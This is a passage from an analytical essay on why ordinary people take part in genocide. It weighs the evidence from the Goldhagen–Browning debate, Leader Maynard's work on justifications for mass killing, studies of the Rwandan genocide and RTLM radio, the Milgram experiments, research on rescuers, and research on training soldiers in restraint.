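All this testimony is open to doubt because suspects had good reason to talk about cowardice and keep quiet about what they had thought of Jews. West German law treated racial hatred as one of the base motives that turn a killing into murder. Browning notes that the interrogators barely asked about antisemitism, and he leaves open how much it mattered to these men.

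### Ordinary men or willing executioners

The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen read the same files and concluded that it mattered more than everything else put together. He and Browning argued the point face to face in Washington, an exchange published as Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier's *The "Willing Executioners"/"Ordinary Men" Debate* (1996). Goldhagen's case goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody forced these men to kill, and many knew that they could refuse.
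2. Many did more than their orders required. They volunteered, tortured their victims, and took photographs as souvenirs.
3. They treated Jews worse than their other victims.
4. Pressure from comrades, obedience and ambition can't explain all of this, but a sincere belief that Jews were evil and dangerous can.
5. The killers were a fair sample of ordinary Germans, so most other Germans would have killed too.

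Goldhagen's strongest evidence for the third step is a march of prisoners from the Helmbrechts camp in the last weeks of the war. On the second day, an adjutant of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told the guards to stop killing Jews and to treat them well. Over the next three weeks, the guards killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women and none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women who had set out with them. Orders can't explain these killings. Goldhagen also points out that the perpetrators could refuse when something offended them. Captain Wolfgang Hoffmann, who led one of the battalion's companies in its massacres, indignantly refused to sign a pledge not to steal because he thought it impertinent to ask this of a decent German soldier.

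Browning replied with cases in which belief about Jews couldn't have been the cause. In January 1943 some men of the battalion were about to go to the cinema when they heard that a Pole had shot a German policeman. They went to the village of Niezdów, where they found only old people, shot 12 to 15 of them, mostly women, and then went to the cinema. The battalion included 14 young men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up with German antisemitism. A German witness said that they took part in every action after Józefów. Two of them wrote memoirs that listed each small act of defiance they could remember but never mentioned Jews. Browning infers that the Luxembourgers shot like everybody else. This is plausible, but the evidence is one witness's statement and the absence of Jews from two memoirs.

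He also had the testimony of Oswald Rufeisen, who had no reason to flatter the Germans. Rufeisen, a Jew passing as a Pole, worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in what is now Belarus. Three of the 13 policemen there always stayed away from the killing of Jews, and no one bothered them about it. One of the others was a sadist. Most seemed to regard the killing as dirty work best not discussed.

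The argument about peer pressure is harder to settle. Goldhagen says that if the men feared being called cowards but didn't fear being called friends of the Jews, they must have agreed that the killing was right. Browning thinks this assumes the men were thinking mainly about the victims. One policeman was thinking about himself when he didn't take up Trapp's offer. He said he thought he could cope, and that the Jews would not escape their fate even if he refused.

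The fifth step fails even if the other four succeed. A fair sample of Germans can show what other Germans would have done in that forest, but not whether they would have done it because of their existing beliefs or because of the conditions there. German historians mostly rejected the step too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Germans Denounce Holocaust Theory*. One of them, Norbert Frei, agreed that antisemitism had pervaded the Third Reich but not that nearly all of German society wanted genocide.

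Both men may be right about some of the killers. Williams (2020) argues in *The Complexity of Evil* that people take part in genocide because of their own group, how they see the victims, or what they stand to gain, and that any one of these can be enough for a given person. Hoffmann and the man who vomited belonged to the same battalion. Still, antisemitism probably affected even the men who never thought about it, since it is easier to worry about looking weak in front of your friends if you have learned to care very little about the people you are shooting.

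### Killing in the name of security

The political theorist Jonathan Leader Maynard thinks both sides look for ideology in the wrong place. In *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022), he accepts that fanatics are rare among killers and that orders, peer pressure and war all matter. But he argues that these pressures lead to massacre only where people already hold certain ideas. These are mostly ordinary beliefs about war, crime and national security, extended until civilians look like legitimate targets. He calls the people who promote them security hardliners.

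In his earlier paper, Leader Maynard (2014), in *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, distinguished three ways in which such an idea can work. It can make someone want to kill, it can make killing seem permissible to someone who has another motive, or it can help him live with having done it. Even the last can keep a massacre going, since a man who cannot justify Monday's shooting to himself may not turn up on Tuesday. Leader Maynard found six kinds of justification that recur from one atrocity to the next:

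| Justification | What it tells people | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dehumanisation | The victims are less than human | A Japanese general said his side thought of the Chinese victims at Nanjing as things |
| Guilt-attribution | The victims, as a group, have done terrible wrongs | Hutu killers recalled blaming all Tutsi for their constant troubles |
| Threat-construction | The victims are dangerous, so killing them is self-defence | The Suharto government in Indonesia called the communists it targeted "gangs of security disruptors" |
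| Deagentification | Nobody is really choosing this, because it has to happen | The Nazi official Martin Bormann described the struggle between nations as a law of nature |
| Virtuetalk | Killing shows duty and toughness, and pity shows weakness | Bolsheviks heard that they should throw their "bourgeois humanitarianism" out of the window |
| Future-bias | Huge benefits later outweigh the deaths now | A Soviet citizen remembered being ready for any sacrifice because the Five Year Plans would bring communism |

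The book revises the list slightly, replacing dehumanisation with the denial that the victims share any identity with the killers. This covers people who regard their victims as fully human but foreign. It also fits the experiment about breaking a stranger's thumb, where people who thought the man deserved it did not need to see him as less human.

Most people have no means of checking these claims. They learn nearly everything they know about politics from people they trust, and if those people are wrong, careful thought may not help. Melita Maschmann, who had belonged to the girls' branch of the Hitler Youth, wrote after the war that as a child she had believed that Jews were wicked just as she believed that the earth was round, because the adults treated it as fact.

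The sixth justification is a mathematical error. People who justify atrocities tend to treat the future benefit as certain, so their calculation always favours killing if the promised future is good enough. But a general who bombs a city, killing 1,000 civilians to save 10,000, can expect to save more people than he kills only if his chance of success is better than one in ten. If it is one in fifty, he can expect to save 200.

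Britain's area bombing of German cities is a useful test of the theory because a democracy carried it out, with airmen who were not fanatics, for a cause that most people still consider just. Leader Maynard counts aerial bombardment among the possible forms of mass killing. Nazi Germany was a real threat, and in 1942 Britain had no army on the European mainland, so it was easy to argue that there was no alternative. Arthur Harris, who ran the bombing, said that the Germans had sown the wind and would reap the whirlwind, blaming the whole population. In March 1942 Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, calculated that bombing could drive about a third of Germans from their homes by the middle of 1943 and break the people's spirit. The scientists Henry Tizard and Patrick Blackett checked his figures and thought them five or six times too high. The bombing went ahead, and in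 July 1943 it killed about 37,000 people in Hamburg, the home town of Trapp's men. Germany fought on for almost two more years.

The comparison has limits, because the Allies stopped bombing when Germany surrendered, whereas the Germans were killing people who had never been at war with them. Some philosophers also defend the early raids, when Britain might have lost. But nearly every justification on the list had some truth in it in 1942, so area bombing shows the danger of such reasoning better than the Nazi examples do. A person could hold these beliefs on good evidence, reason with some care, and still overestimate what killing civilians would achieve.

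### Fear and pressure in Rwanda

Rwanda's government, controlled by members of the Hutu majority, had been fighting the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mainly of Tutsi, since 1990. On 6 April 1994 unknown attackers shot down the president's plane and the war resumed. Over the next hundred days soldiers, militias and a great many ordinary Hutu killed at least 500,000 people, most of them Tutsi.

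In 2002 the political scientist Scott Straus surveyed 210 randomly chosen men and women in 15 prisons who had confessed to taking part in the Rwandan genocide and been sentenced. Their reasons included fear, obedience, anger, revenge and the chance to loot or take land. Straus (2013) concludes in *The Order of Genocide* that the main drivers were fear in wartime and intimidation by other Hutu. Ethnic categories mattered mostly as background, by shaping whom people feared.

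In Rwanda, a core of local officials and violent young men usually started the killing in a community, often after pushing aside moderates who had tried to keep the peace. They went from house to house, and to markets and bars, collecting other men. A man who opened his door to a dozen armed neighbours had to decide on the spot whether to join them, and refusing could mark him as an accomplice of the rebels. The country's dense population and efficient local government also left few places to hide.

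Prisoners have a reason to say that others made them do it, but evidence from people who didn't kill partly supports Straus's account. *The Psychology of Security Threats in Ethnic Warfare* (McDoom, 2011) draws on a survey of ordinary Rwandans and on radio broadcasts from the civil war. As the rebels became more threatening, Hutu increasingly saw the war as a conflict between ethnic groups, spoke worse of Tutsi, treated every Tutsi as an enemy, and demanded loyalty from one another. More than half of those surveyed had committed no violence, yet many of them had come to think this way, so hostile beliefs were much more common than killing. McDoom concludes that fear prepared people to support violence, and that whether they took part depended more on opportunity.

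Hutu in Rwanda had some reason to fear the advancing rebels. The belief that the rebels would kill Hutu if they won resembles the reasoning that can make a first strike look sensible. It became a reason for genocide only when people extended it from the rebel soldiers to their Tutsi neighbors.

### What hate radio did

One popular explanation gives belief a much bigger role. Radio-Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a private station that hardliners founded in 1993, called Tutsi cockroaches and sometimes broadcast the names of people to attack. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, compared radio there to the voice of God.

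The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) found a way to estimate how many people the station turned into killers. His method runs as follows:

1. FM radio waves travel roughly in straight lines, so a hill between a transmitter and a village can block the signal.
2. From the transmitters' position and power and a map of the terrain, a computer can estimate how much of each village could receive RTLM.
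3. Two villages in the same district, at a similar height and distance from the transmitter, may differ in reception only because a hill happens to stand in the way of one.
4. If more people took part in the genocide in the village with better reception, the broadcasts are the likeliest reason.

He measured participation by counting the people in each village whom local courts later prosecuted. He estimated that RTLM was responsible for about 10 per cent of participation, or some 51,000 perpetrators. Most of the effect on militia participation was indirect, because better reception in one village also raised participation in nearby villages.

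Straus had already raised doubts about claims of this kind in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*. He points out that fewer than 10 per cent of Rwandans owned a radio, that RTLM probably didn't reach much of the country, and that killing began early in several places it didn't reach. Most of the killing was over by early May, but the most inflammatory surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards. When he asked the prisoners whether radio had led them to take part, 85 per cent said no, and none named it as their main reason.

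These points are strong evidence against the idea of a nation that killed on the radio's instructions, but much weaker evidence against an estimate of 10 per cent. Fifteen per cent of Straus's prisoners said that radio did lead them to take part, and they had committed more violence than the rest. Straus thinks radio emboldened the most extreme people and signalled who was in charge, and he calls its effect marginal but real. The surviving transcripts include only four broadcasts from the first month, so we can learn little from them about what listeners heard then. A farmer whom the local thugs collected from his house would truthfully say that radio had nothing to do with his taking part, even if the thugs had been listening to it all morning.

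Gordon Danning (2018) criticizes the new method, arguing that a map of where people *could* hear a station doesn't show who listened, and that other evidence about Rwanda makes a large effect unlikely. The first objection is less damaging than it sounds, because if hardly anyone listened, it is hard to see why participation would be higher where reception was better. But hills can impede travel as well as radio signals, so a village with a clear view of a transmitter may also be easier for a lorry full of militiamen to reach. Yanagizawa-Drott allowed for many such differences, but he can't have measured them all. The station probably did add to the killing, but the exact figure of 51,000 deserves little confidence.

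Even with a reliable figure for RTLM's effect on the violence, we wouldn't know what listeners learned. RTLM may have convinced them that Tutsi deserved to die, or it may have told people who already wanted their neighbour's land that nobody would punish them for taking it. Only the first is a change in belief about the victims.

### Why people obeyed Milgram

Many of Straus's prisoners said they took part because the authorities told them to. Stanley Milgram's experiments, which began at Yale in 1961, are the usual evidence that ordinary people will hurt someone for this reason. Each volunteer thought he was helping with memory research. Whenever another man gave a wrong answer, the volunteer was told to give him a stronger electric shock, in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The man was an actor and received no shocks. In the best-known versions, most volunteers continued to 450 volts.

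Milgram argued that a person who accepts someone else's authority enters an "agentic state", in which he sees himself as an instrument for carrying out the other person's wishes. He therefore stops asking whether the act is right and concentrates on doing it properly. On this view, the volunteers' own beliefs about the experiment hardly matter.

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think Milgram's volunteers carried on almost entirely because the experimenter had persuaded them that the research was worthwhile and that they were working on it with him. They call this engaged followership. If they are right, the volunteers thought they were doing something good, though unpleasant, so they weren't switching off their consciences.

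The script in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments gives Haslam and Reicher some support. When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases in order, beginning with a polite request to continue and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". Only the last is plainly an order. When Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in the 2000s, every participant who heard the fourth phrase refused. But the order may not be why they refused, because only people who had already resisted the first three phrases heard it. So Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney (2014) gave each participant just one kind of prompt. Participants had to choose insulting words to describe pictures of groups. The first picture showed the Ku Klux Klan, and the groups became steadily more pleasant, ending with a family out for a walk. People went further when they heard that the research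 needed them to continue than when they heard an order.

Milgram's variations on his experiment also fit this account. No participants continued to the end when two experimenters disagreed about whether to go on, and only a fifth did when an apparently ordinary man gave the instructions instead of the scientist. But Milgram could explain both results as a breakdown of authority, so they don't show which theory is right.

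The evidence that Haslam and Reicher have most trouble explaining comes from interviews Milgram recorded minutes after the sessions. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz (2017) studied 91 of these recordings. Volunteers who had continued to the end seldom cited the value of science, and often said they had assumed the man wasn't really being harmed. Haslam and Reicher reply that volunteers trusted the experimenter about this because they identified with him. That may be so, but their theory is hard to test with such interviews if it fits both kinds of answer. And if many volunteers believed that no one was being hurt, the experiment has less to do with genocide than either side supposes.

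Neither theory explains Józefów well. Trapp gave each man a choice, which should have weakened the agentic state. He also wept, complained about the order and stayed away from the shooting, so he was a poor advocate for the cause. Most of the men shot anyway, and afterwards they talked about how refusing would have made them look to one another.

### Asking the killers again

For *Listening to the Perpetrators of Genocide* (2024), the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and her team interviewed former perpetrators in Rwanda in 2021 and in Cambodia in 2023, asking them directly about obedience. Of the 49 Rwandans whose answers she analysed, 33 said they had killed because the "bad government" told them to. Nine blamed the group they had gone out with, and nobody gave both reasons. Ten said that others had forced them, four had wanted to loot, and only two mentioned hatred of Tutsi.

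These figures may overstate the role of obedience. The interviews took place 27 years after the killing. By then the Rwandan state had taught that bad leaders caused the genocide, and prisoners who confessed in the right spirit had gone home early. Caspar herself points out that Rwandans disobey when it suits them. In the 1980s some farmers illegally uprooted their coffee trees when the price fell, and others later hid in banana groves to avoid compulsory meetings. Many killers also tortured their victims, which no order required.

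The Cambodian interviews were less informative. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled from 1975 to 1979, caused the deaths of over a million people. Caspar's team interviewed 60 former members, and all of them denied ever having hurt anyone, including ten soldiers or guards who had taken prisoners to the killing fields.

Caspar also asked what stopped them, which earlier researchers had rarely done. Most of the Rwandans said that only the arrival of the RPF had ended the killing, but 18 said that they had stopped of their own accord at some point. Of these, one got tired, another found that the remaining Tutsi lived too far away, and four credited God. Seven said they had realised that what they were doing was wrong. One of the seven explained that he had destroyed a neighbour's house though they had no quarrel. He had noticed that the reason he had been given did not apply to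 this neighbour. He may have worked this out in prison, but if he thought it at the time, it is a clear case of moral reasoning ending someone's part in a genocide.

### Rescuers

Some people under the same regimes risked their lives to save the intended victims. In the 1980s Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed 406 people who had rescued Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe, along with others who had not. About 37 per cent of the rescuers had first helped mainly in response to the suffering of a person in front of them, 11 per cent had acted on a principle such as justice, and 52 per cent had done what they thought their church, family or resistance network expected of them. Conformity therefore explains much of the rescuing, and it also helps to explain the shooting at Józefów.

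Many rescuers didn't recall making a decision. Kristen Monroe, who interviewed them, often heard some version of "What else could I do?" Otto Ohlendorf, whose unit murdered tens of thousands of Jews in the Soviet Union, defended himself to his wife in similar words. In a letter quoted by Goldhagen, he asks her, "what else could we have done?" People can feel they have no alternative whether or not they are right. The rescuers assumed that a stranger at the door was a human being in trouble, while Ohlendorf assumed that he was fighting demons.

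Being asked to help also mattered. Federico Varese and Meir Yaish (2000) reanalyzed the Oliners' data and found that nearly everyone who was asked for help gave it. People who had turned a family away may have been less willing to say so forty years later. Even so, many decent people may have done nothing because nobody asked them.

Robert Braun (2016) showed that a religious group's position as a local minority can matter more than its doctrine. He compared the fates of nearly all Dutch Jews with the locations of churches. Jews in Protestant areas were more likely to escape deportation if they lived near a Catholic church, as were Jews in Catholic areas if they lived near a Protestant one. Differences in theology can't explain a pattern that held for both churches, so Braun argues that local religious minorities felt more for another threatened minority and were close-knit enough to hide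 people without being discovered. Rwanda's Muslims, a small minority whose leaders had spoken out against the killing, likewise sheltered many Tutsi and by most accounts largely refused to take part.

Beliefs about who belongs to the nation may help prevent genocide. In *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015), Straus compares Rwanda and Sudan with Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal, which also went through war or crisis but without genocide. He thinks the last three avoided it partly because their leaders had long described the nation as made up of several peoples. A politician who wanted to destroy one of those peoples would have had to argue against what people had learned at school. With so few countries, it is hard to rule out other explanations, such as how threatened each government was.

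### Training soldiers in restraint

The International Committee of the Red Cross has twice studied what makes soldiers obey rules about whom they may not kill. In 2004 it concluded that armies should rely on law, orders and punishment more than on moral persuasion, because soldiers too easily find excuses for violating their own values. *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018) partly revised that conclusion. It found that rules still matter, but that soldiers follow them more reliably when they see restraint as part of who they are, and not only as a legal requirement.

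The political scientist Andrew Bell, who contributed research on the Australian and Philippine armies to the second report, had found something similar in Uganda. In the 1980s the rebels of the National Resistance Army spent much time teaching recruits a code of conduct and discussing politics with them, and they executed soldiers who murdered civilians. They killed far fewer civilians than the government army they were fighting. Bell credits the culture this training created. But the rebels also depended on villagers for food and information, so they had a selfish reason not to harm them. Once they had taken power, their army committed abuses in the north.

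Christopher Warner and his colleagues (2011) measured more directly what training can do during a war. They evaluated a course for an American infantry brigade in Iraq, in which officers used film clips to start discussions about how to treat civilians. The share of surveyed soldiers who admitted to damaging private property unnecessarily fell from 14 per cent before the course to 5 per cent afterwards, and the share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36 to 59 per cent. The study had no comparison group and relied on soldiers' accounts of their own conduct, and some may simply have learned what answers to give. The strongest predictor of misconduct was how much combat a soldier had been through.
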